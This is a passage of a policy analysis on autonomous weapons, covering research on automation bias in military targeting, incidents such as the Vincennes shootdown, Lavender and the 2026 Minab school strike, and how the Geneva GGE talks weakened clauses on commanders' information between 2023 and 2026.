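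According to 한겨레21, Russia, India and Israel objected that some terms were unclear. Russia said it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how to apply them, though it offered to work on definitions. The UAE agreed that there were no common definitions, and the UK accepted that the words had no distinct legal meaning but noted that engineers use them widely. The objection was fair on 2 September but became less convincing on 3 September, when Nottingham supplied definitions that delegations could have adopted or corrected.

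Israel's version of the objection is stronger. Its delegate told the group that it was unclear what precise standards the terms set or how they related to IHL, and singled out "traceable". Nottingham's definitions describe the four properties but don't specify how much of each a weapon needs, and Nottingham's representative found "adequately reliable" unclear for that reason. But IHL already relies on "excessive" and "feasible", which have no numerical thresholds either. The lack of a standard was a reason to write one, along the lines Australia had suggested, but the group removed all four terms from its final report.

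## Whether people can use the information they are given

Suppose the commander's staff tell her that the munition detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones, and that the district holds ten military vehicles and 1,990 civilian ones. This briefing would satisfy most versions of an information standard. She may still conclude that a flagged vehicle is 98% likely to be military, when the true probability is 19%.

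Doctors make the same mistake. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 students and physicians at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in a thousand and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 got this right, and almost half answered 95%.

People can also understand the information but still fail to act on it, because they have too little time or trust the screen more than their own observations.

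### How a rule can be met on paper

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It causes errors of commission and errors of omission. Suppose a supervisor is watching live video from the munition. He makes an error of commission if the software marks a tractor as a tank and he lets the strike go ahead, although the video clearly shows a tractor. He makes an error of omission if a bus stops beside a real tank and he overlooks the bus because the software raised no alert. Both errors can happen even when a rule requiring live video is followed.

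People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's output when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. This can kill civilians too, for example if a supervisor overrules software that has correctly classified a vehicle as civilian.

Supervisors lose vigilance when errors are rare. A supervisor who reviews 100 flagged vehicles a day, using software that is wrong once in 500, will encounter an error about every five days. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Better software can therefore make the supervisor worse at catching errors, although fewer errors may still get through overall. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and the supervisor misses a fifth of its errors, an error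 gets through in 2% of cases. If the software is wrong 1% of the time and he misses four fifths of its errors, the figure is 0.8%.

Overload means having more material than a person can take in. A disclosure rule could make it worse by adding a long test report to every briefing. Under time pressure, even a little material may be too much. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who also supervises drones. Software quickly presents a list of targets, and in the rush the pilot overlooks that one is a civilian aircraft.

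### Experiments with the public and with cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. Most then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could keep or change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

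Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23% of the time. When the suggestion came from an algorithm, those who knew least about AI changed about 20% of their answers, those with moderate knowledge 25%, and those with the most knowledge 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator more inclined to defer to an algorithm than no introduction would.

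They also found that people with little general trust in AI paid hardly any attention to whether the algorithm had been tested. An information standard would have staff tell the commander about such testing, but many participants barely used this information. Because some of the suggestions were correct, changing an answer was not in itself an error. The study therefore measures readiness to defer better than it measures bias.

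Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds, participants could check the algorithm's suggestion against a guide. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice in these rounds 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Their more prominent figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower, apparently because they include rounds in which the advice was right.

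The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public. This is encouraging because it suggests that trained people use information about testing. But the description was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, so the cadets would presumably believe a false assurance as readily as a true one.

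The study can't show which part of a West Point education helped, if any. Cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for this gap in accuracy.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm about 45% of the time. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so expected if every easy round with an algorithm were counted (236 × 5 × 4/9).

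In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found far more deference. They showed 135 university participants and 423 online participants eight aerial images for two thirds of a second each, half marked as containing enemies and half as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as containing enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then decided whether to fire a missile.

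When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and had stressed that the decision was theirs, so a general warning did little to prevent these errors. When the robot agreed, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

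These participants could not check the robot's answer, because the image without its mark gave no clue to the right answer. People who are unsure of their memory may reasonably defer to a partner who seems competent. Reviewers who see only a pair of coordinates and a score are in much the same position, and their training will not help much if they have nothing to compare the coordinates and score with.

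### Experiments with serving personnel

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats in sonar images of the seabed. Software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly, and the operators accepted or rejected each one. They worked in several sessions over about 24 hours without sleep.

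| Participants | Could they check the advice? | How often they followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians, Holbrook and colleagues | No | 58% and 67% of random disagreements |
| Young public, Kahn and colleagues | Yes, against a guide | 18% of wrong advice |
| Cadets, Kahn and colleagues | Yes, against a guide | 8% of wrong advice |
| Naval operators, Smith and colleagues | Yes, by examining the sonar image | 21% to 27% of wrong cues |

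The measures differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, trained operators doing their own job accepted more than a fifth of the wrong cues and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. When rested, they found 79% of the main targets with or without the software.

Fatigue did not reduce the share of targets participants found, but it made their confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. By the last session, they were more confident in their false alarms than at the start. In real missions, others use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to deal with a threat, so an operator who has been awake all night could mislead them even if the form is filled in correctly.

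*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by contrast, found no automation bias. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers rather than software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed this gap. He complains that legal scholars often assume automation bias without evidence, but warns against relying too heavily on one study.

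The complaint is fair, but the experiment measured willingness to approve strikes, and an officer can distrust software and still miss its mistakes. An officer who approves 60% of the software's proposals and 70% of his colleagues' is averse to the software, but he may still be approving many of its wrong proposals. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also suggested that the personnel may have behaved differently because researchers were watching.

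All these experiments concern decision support, or a supervisor judging one particular object. None had a commander use error rates and a traffic count to decide whether to activate an autonomous weapon. The answers to the 1978 question about the medical test may be the closest evidence on that decision.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

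The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis could track an aircraft but not recognise its type. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but one operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain believed that an F-14 was attacking, and had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, which the crew had to read from smaller displays.

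Aegis worked as decision support here, because people identified the aircraft and authorised the missiles. The case suggests that automation bias is not the only danger, since the system's data were right and the crew believed each other instead. Aegis would have met a rule requiring accurate data on altitude and transponder codes, but a display that showed plainly whether the aircraft was climbing might have helped more.

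The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in March 2003 made the opposite error by believing a screen that wrongly showed an anti-radiation missile. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. A person approved this launch, so the Patriot's classification also served as decision support.

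Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. He apparently did not mean for them to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready.

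In that mode a Patriot is an autonomous weapon, so the second case is about activating one, and the officer needed to know what his order would do. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents to machine error combined with an organisational habit of favouring the automated settings.

### Lavender

Lavender is Israeli software that helps intelligence officers find suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

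The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

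Lavender is a decision-support system, and it is unclear from the public evidence how carefully people checked its output. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a file that someone else has examined thoroughly, but nobody can examine a person's telephone records and associates in that time. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the crucial human decision came earlier, when a commander chose how certain an identification had to be. An information standard that applied only to the officer approving each strike would not cover that decision.

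### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes average about one target every 86 seconds, although many teams worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its programmers intended, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

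Maven is a decision-support system. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggested munitions. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as writing in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

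On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Just Security, a preliminary American inquiry concluded that US forces were likely responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target because it had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. Satellite images showed that between 2013 and 2016 the building had been fenced off and painted in bright colours, and playgrounds had been added.

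Maven's role is less clear. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people and outdated data. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, which lists overreliance on AI, old satellite images and staff cuts among the causes. These accounts are compatible, because software can pass on an old label that people then approve.

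Whoever approved the strike could have had coordinates, a target category and an image without knowing that the building was a school. Analysts can compare new satellite images with old ones to find changes, but Semafor reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison. Without it, reviewers had little reason to doubt the target category. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that reviewers also missed a note identifying the site as a school. Humans may well have made the final decisions, as Cooper says, but in this case that did not protect the children.

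Lawfare argues that the strike was the kind of mistake that US practices for reducing civilian harm were meant to prevent, before the Pentagon scrapped them. If so, the strike happened partly because fewer people were responsible for identifying civilian sites such as the school.

### Confidence scores and explanations

One possible remedy is for software to display how certain it is. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that clinicians agreed with the AI less often and took longer to make a diagnosis when its stated confidence was low. Commanders would want reviewers to react the same way. But *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but were not enough on their own to improve the decisions that person and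 machine made together.

The confidence score also has to be accurate. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, a Spanish version of a Military Times article. A reviewer who relied on that score would have done worse than one who had never seen it. Testers should therefore check the scores against results in the conditions where people will use them, and staff should hide scores that prove inaccurate.

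Commanders may understand uncertainty better as a count than as a rate. In a 1998 experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 48 doctors solved medical problems similar to the 1978 one. They got 10% right when the information came as percentages and 46% when it came as numbers of patients. The commander's briefing could therefore state that if the munitions search the whole district, they will flag about 49 vehicles, 40 of them civilian. Even with counts, more than half of the doctors' answers were wrong, so staff should do the calculation for the commander.

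Explanations of an AI's answers do not reliably help people use them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answer, they were right 49.8% of the time, much less often than if they had copied it. Adding an explanation barely changed their accuracy, at 48.8%, but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists scored sleep recordings, and explanations raised their average trust in the AI from 7.3 to 8.8, slightly above their trust in their own scoring. At least one participant had high trust but poor results.

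Explanations seem to work better when they point to something the user can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI's help, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. It also cites research showing that explanations help when they reveal where and why the AI might fail. This suggests that a targeting system's explanation such as "vehicle has a turret, see outlined area" would be more useful than a general account of how the classifier works. In *Black Box Warfare*, detailed information made officers as willing to follow software as to follow colleagues, which is an improvement only if the software is reliable.

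### Training, review time and a second reviewer

The West Point results are tentative evidence that training helps, because Kahn and colleagues did not assign anyone to be trained. The Patriot crew had also been trained, but in the wrong things. Crews probably need practice with false alarms and with the errors that testers found in their own weapon. They would also need refresher training after a software update, because they may have learned to watch for errors that the new version no longer makes.

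A minimum review time, one possible response to reports of 20-second approvals, would help only if the reviewer had something to examine. None of the experiments above varied time alone. Participants changed their answers slightly more often in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. Holbrook and colleagues let participants look at the final image for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to the robot.

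Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance among people planning healthy meals. Participants in their own study had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, so an initial judgement alone is evidently not enough to prevent overreliance.

Longer reviews also reduce the number of strikes. Reviewing 37,000 files takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Armed forces would object to the delay, but it may be partly desirable. Shereshevsky argues that armies have often shown restraint simply because they could not find and attack every lawful target, and that software that proposes fifty targets a day removes this limit.

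A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each accepted 23% of wrong cues, as the naval operators did in their last session, and their errors were independent, both would accept a wrong cue about 5% of the time. At Minab, two reviewers reading the same outdated label would probably have made the same mistake, and each might have felt more confident because the other agreed. The second reviewer should therefore work from a different source and answer before learning the first reviewer's answer.

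That source could be a machine. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. Such checks could catch another school wrongly listed as a military target, provided the second system doesn't draw on the same old database and reviewers don't take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is military.

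### What a rule would have to require

The GGE's May 2025 draft would have had states detect and reduce automation bias as much as possible, but it is hard to tell whether a state has done that. An information standard could set a more testable requirement, that the people who will use the information first show that they can use it.

An armed force could plant errors in realistic exercises, at the normal pace of work and at the end of a long shift, and count how many its crews catch. If a crew catches all of 29 independent planted errors, the force can be 95% confident that the crew catches at least 90% of such errors. If crews caught only half the errors when they each watched six munitions, the force would have to give them fewer munitions or keep the weapons away from civilians. The exercises would also include sound recommendations, because a crew that rejected everything would catch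 every planted error.

For each attack, the rule could require the date and source of the latest check on the target and its surroundings, and at least one check that does not depend on the software's recommendation. With an autonomous weapon, nobody can check the particular target before activation, so the independent check would cover the area and the kinds of vehicle in it. The commander could then state in her own words how many civilian vehicles she expects the munition to flag and what would make her call off the attack. If she answers that 2% of the vehicles it flags will be civilian, her staff will know before launch that she has misunderstood the briefing.

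A person can't usefully review an incoming rocket in the few seconds before a defensive gun must fire. The gun's crew would instead have to show beforehand that they can tell which mode the system is in, what each order will make it do, and when to switch it off.

The duty must also apply to the people who set the pace of decisions and the thresholds. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the operator. A reviewer whose commander expects a decision every 20 seconds cannot use a ten-page file, however good it is. The rule would have to let the reviewer refuse or postpone an approval without penalty, and treat a missing answer as a refusal.

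## What the Geneva talks wrote and removed, 2023 to 2026

The GGE never drafted a rule that a commander must have adequate information before activating an autonomous weapon. It put parts of such a rule in separate clauses on the weapon's effects, legal assessment, testing, training and display screens, and most of these clauses were only recommendations. In September 2026, in the last days of its mandate, the group dropped several of the clauses and weakened at least one other.

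### From guiding principles to a rolling text

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the CCW's parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. These hold people responsible for decisions to use the weapons and call for legal reviews, but none requires a user to have any particular information. Under the third, which comes closest, states should decide how much human-machine interaction a weapon needs by considering the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities, among other factors. Somebody has to know these facts to apply the principle, but it doesn't specify who.

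The group's 2023 report asked states, when necessary, to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an operation, and to give operators appropriate training and instructions. That November, the parties gave the group its mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025).

The Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed a draft in 2024 and revised it throughout the talks, so delegates called it the rolling text. He told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had spent 30 days in formal sessions over three years, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. UNODA (2026) lists the later versions: rolling texts of 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, draft reports of 7 July and 3 September, and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Paragraph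 numbers changed between versions, so the same clause can have different numbers in different debates.

### The text of December 2025

The December text of the GGE on LAWS prohibits some uses outright. Elsewhere it uses "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, and nearly all the provisions that would inform a commander are recommendations.

The main exception is a prohibition on using a LAWS if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. If the commander with the loitering munition had no basis for estimating how many civilian cars it would hit, this clause would forbid the launch. But the clause does not specify who must be able to anticipate the effects, so a defence ministry could argue that its engineers can, even if nobody has told the commander what they know.

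Under another clause, States should ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. This clause covers the commander, whom the prohibition does not mention, but it is only a recommendation.

The same list of recommendations includes "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. This is the closest the text comes to requiring an informed person to make the decision. However, the clause sets no time for the assessment, so the human could be a lawyer who examined the munition years earlier. It also does not require anyone to give the assessor current facts.

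The text then says that states should ensure the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood by:". After the colon, the text lists two methods instead of people. One is testing, including realistic simulations, and the other is guidance and training for operators and the chain of command. A state could therefore claim to have complied by running the tests and courses, without checking whether anyone had understood the weapon. Under a later heading on accountability, the text adds that states should provide understandable human-machine interfaces and train personnel to understand what the autonomous functions can and can't do in the anticipated circumstances of use.

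Further recommendations would keep the commander's information accurate after she receives it. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, for example through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention. States should also review modifications that significantly affect how the weapon finds and engages targets. Without these safeguards, the munition she launches could differ from the one the testers examined, which could make her briefing wrong.

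Under one clause, states "must" take all the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account in the design, development and use of LAWS. This gives the recommendations some force, though probably not much, because a state that considered better training and decided against it would arguably have taken it into account. States must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations of IHL. These could help establish what a commander knew.

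The text covers knowledge of the weapon much more fully than knowledge of the place being attacked. If a state followed every clause, its commander would have training, a readable screen and an understanding of the munition's limits. She would presumably also get a traffic count, because she couldn't adequately anticipate the effects without one. But the text doesn't mention the count, how old it may be or the military advantage she expects from the attack.

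Article 36 had defended this way of drafting in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Article 36 argued that "human judgment and control" is only shorthand, and that states have to give it substance through specific duties to control the context and understand the weapon. Article 36 thought the rolling text was doing that. The argument is sound, but it makes the specific clauses more important, because deleting them would leave only the shorthand.

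### The June draft and a possible way out

The December text does not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable". According to 한겨레21, the rolling text of 5 June 2026 contained a clause requiring all four. The June text also had the prohibition on effects that cannot be anticipated and limited, the review of modified weapons and the limit on the number of engagements. A commander could therefore have expected more information, at least about how the weapon would behave, from a state that followed the June draft than from one that followed the December text.

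By 2 September it was clear that the clause on the four properties might not survive. Speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, Utrecht University offered a way to lose the words and keep the substance. According to the United Nations transcript, its representative argued that most of the substance was already in other paragraphs:

- Predictability was in paragraph 32, the prohibition on using a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated.
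- Reliability was in the paragraphs on mission parameters, testing and bias in data sets.
- Explainability was in the requirement that people understand the weapon's expected use and anticipated effects, and in the paragraph on understandable interfaces.
- Traceability was hardly there at all, so the two institutions proposed a sentence asking states to keep records such as operational logs.

This proposal was sensible, because a commander gains little from a rule that a weapon must be "explainable" if another rule already ensures that she understands what it will do. But it depended on the other paragraphs staying in the text.

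### The last two days

The ICRC had recognized this danger in August, when it urged the parties in a working paper to preserve the elements in the draft report as a baseline (ICRC, 2026).

On the morning of 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he had deleted a paragraph under which states would not manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. The same problem affects much of the text, because a state told that it "should" do what the law already requires may conclude that it has a choice.

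The Chair made a smaller change that matters more for information. He altered the paragraph on capabilities and effects so that states would ensure only that these can be understood, because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". If a munition comes with a clear manual but the commander never receives a copy, its effects can be understood even though she does not understand them. The Chair was right that no state can guarantee what an officer understands, but a state can test its officers before it lets them use the weapon, and the earlier wording gave it more reason to do so.

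Several delegations said that morning that nothing more should be cut from the text. Switzerland called it a minimum basis and warned that any further deletion or dilution could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil considered wholesale deletion or further dilution untenable. South Korea was generally ready to accept the draft as it stood.

The four technical terms were still in that draft but are absent from the report the group adopted. The prohibition on effects that cannot be anticipated was probably removed during the same two days. The Chair did not list it among his deletions on 3 September, and by the next day the paragraph on legal reviews had moved from number 38 to 37, which suggests that a paragraph before it had been removed. The report is dated 4 September because the Chair proposed to "stop the clock" that evening, according to the United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's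 *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The table compares the December clauses with what is known of the adopted report. The table's sources are Human Rights Watch, 한겨레21, and statements by the Chair and Türkiye.

| Clause | Verb in December 2025 | Adopted report | Effect on information |
|---|---|---|---|
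| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Prohibited | Absent | No express bar on attacking without a basis for estimating harm |
| Users can anticipate effects, with limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements | Should | Limit on engagements absent | Commander may not know how many strikes to expect |
| A human assesses legal obligations, with regard for ethics | Should | Ethics absent; assessment apparently still in the 3 September draft | Little change if the assessment survived |
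| People understand capabilities, limits and effects | Should | Use and effects "can be understood" | Understanding need only be possible |
| System cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human | Should | Accounts differ | Briefing may no longer describe the mission |
| States review significant modifications | Should | Absent | An update may reach users without a new legal review |
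| Understandable interfaces and training | Should | Apparently still there | No clear change |
| Weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Not in December text; in June draft | Absent | No named properties for testers to report on |

한겨레21 lists the clause on mission parameters among the deletions. But hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood "paragraph 36D" not to rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. So some version of the clause probably survived, though perhaps not in its June wording.

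Human Rights Watch adds that the final report no longer mentions design and development, and that its scope narrowed from all international law to IHL. The Chair's later summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", based on wording the United States proposed. Norway had said that this wording would also cover human rights law where it applies in war. The difference in scope has little effect on what information a commander needs, because IHL already includes the duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm. Removing design and development may matter more, because engineers decide long before an attack whether a munition can send back pictures or keep a log.

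Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. The states that wanted a stronger text still joined the consensus. Otherwise there would probably have been no report, which would have been worse for them than for a government that wanted no new rules.

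The changes also set back Utrecht's proposal. The word "predictability" and its clearest substitute, in paragraph 32, were both removed. When the Chair revised the paragraph on investigations on 3 September, he shortened it to what he considered essential, to avoid interfering in states' internal matters, and did not add a sentence on logs. Moon Ah-young of PEACEMOMO, a South Korean peace group, watched the sessions in Geneva and told 한겨레21 that there would now be less basis for tracing what went wrong after an accident.

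The missing prohibition is weak evidence that states do not accept any duty to anticipate a weapon's effects, though a government might now cite it as such. The United States had objected to it partly because it thought other paragraphs already covered the matter. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither create legal obligations nor alter existing ones, and on that understanding, deleting a paragraph did not change the law. States that support the duty have lost a sentence that nearly 130 countries would have agreed to, but they can still argue for the duty from the proportionality rule.

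### The order of two words

Delegates spent much of 1 September debating whether the text should require "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgment". 한겨레21 explains the two ideas using definitions that Pakistan had given the group in September 2025. Judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and the expected civilian harm excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by launching an attack, stopping it or changing its target. On these definitions, a commander needs information mainly to exercise judgement.

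Israel supported putting control first. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept encouraged people to read it as ongoing human control over the system. He argued that in practice people can exercise judgement by designing the system, setting its operational parameters, planning the mission and deciding to activate it, without supervising it continuously.

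Britain's delegate gave a different reason, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed to comply with IHL, because armed forces also control how a capability works and where it operates. Concentrating on one person's responsibility at one moment, she argued, could obscure this wider system of controls. She said people judge the expected effects, as Article 57 requires, and "measures of control" put those judgements into practice. She wanted this stated expressly in the paragraph, and Japan supported her.

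Portugal objected that control must be inherently human, as Britain's delegate acknowledged in reply. Pakistan's delegate argued in detail that people limit the area and duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon, and that no other actor could do so. If "human" described only the judgement, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Pakistan also wanted judgement listed before control because, in practice, people first decide what the law requires and then use control to carry out that decision.

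Norway was very sceptical of reversing the order because it considered "human judgment and control" already "a major concession". But it was willing to consider the new order if the surrounding paragraphs preserved what Norway meant by human control. Canada and Greece also preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Canada's condition was that the sentence describing the human role stay.

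Britain and Pakistan disagreed less than their argument suggests. If a munition's software keeps it inside a boundary on a map, Britain could call the software a measure of control, and Pakistan could reply that a person drew the boundary. They would disagree in practice only if the software could redraw the boundary. On that point Israel proposed more than a change in word order. The Chair's text barred a system from changing its mission parameters unless a human carried out or authorised the change, and Israel wanted to bar only changes that would violate IHL. Under Israel's version, a munition that found no tanks could extend its search into the next town if this was lawful, even though the commander's traffic count covered only the original area.

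Israel also wanted to change the Chair's sentence on direct and indirect control. It proposed replacing the reference to a human determination that the use would be lawful with "provided that the use of LAWS will comply with applicable IHL". Its delegate said that the paragraph should focus on the legal outcome, not the decision-making process through which people reach it.

This objection would apply to any information standard, because such a standard regulates the decision process. IHL does forbid certain outcomes, but Article 57 also regulates how people decide. It requires them to verify targets and take precautions before anyone knows how the attack will turn out. If a commander launches without knowing anything about the traffic and happens to hit only tanks, the outcome is lawful by luck, and a rule on outcomes alone would give her no reason to find out more next time.

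The United States suggested a phrase that would have mentioned information explicitly in the text. As Israel described it, people would consider the contextual factors in good faith, based on information reasonably available at the time. Such wording would protect commanders from being judged in hindsight, as Britain's 1998 declaration does, but it would not set a minimum for the information they need.

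Delegations also disagreed about whether the list of control measures should be compulsory. Israel wanted to introduce it with "can include, where appropriate". Pakistan preferred an obligation, but told the group, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." Norway praised the Chair's introduction because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording helped the group to agree, but a commander cannot learn from it whether her state must limit a mission's duration.

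The adopted report puts control first. The Chair told the preparatory meeting that the report's core is a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, with a description of how people exercise them and related measures. Türkiye listed paragraph 34 among the provisions worded with "must". The order of the drafts suggests this is the paragraph on control and human judgement. If so, that requirement uses a stronger verb than most of the recommendations that would specify what it involves, though Türkiye added that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL.

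The new word order by itself probably does little harm to the information requirements, because judgement is still expressly human and a person needs facts to exercise it. Deleting the clauses does more harm, because they specified some of those facts.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report recommended to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference that the parties endorse the set of elements, without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue.

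At the preparatory meeting a week after the report's adoption, governments disagreed about what to do next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said another round of deliberation would not settle anything. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions. It accepted that human control is important for complying with IHL, but said each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. On that view, each state would also decide how much a commander must know before an attack.

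Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report, preserved the consensus and could win broad support, but it did not ask for a treaty at that meeting. France had told the GGE on 3 September that the elements were not a treaty and that states could refine some of them in later work.

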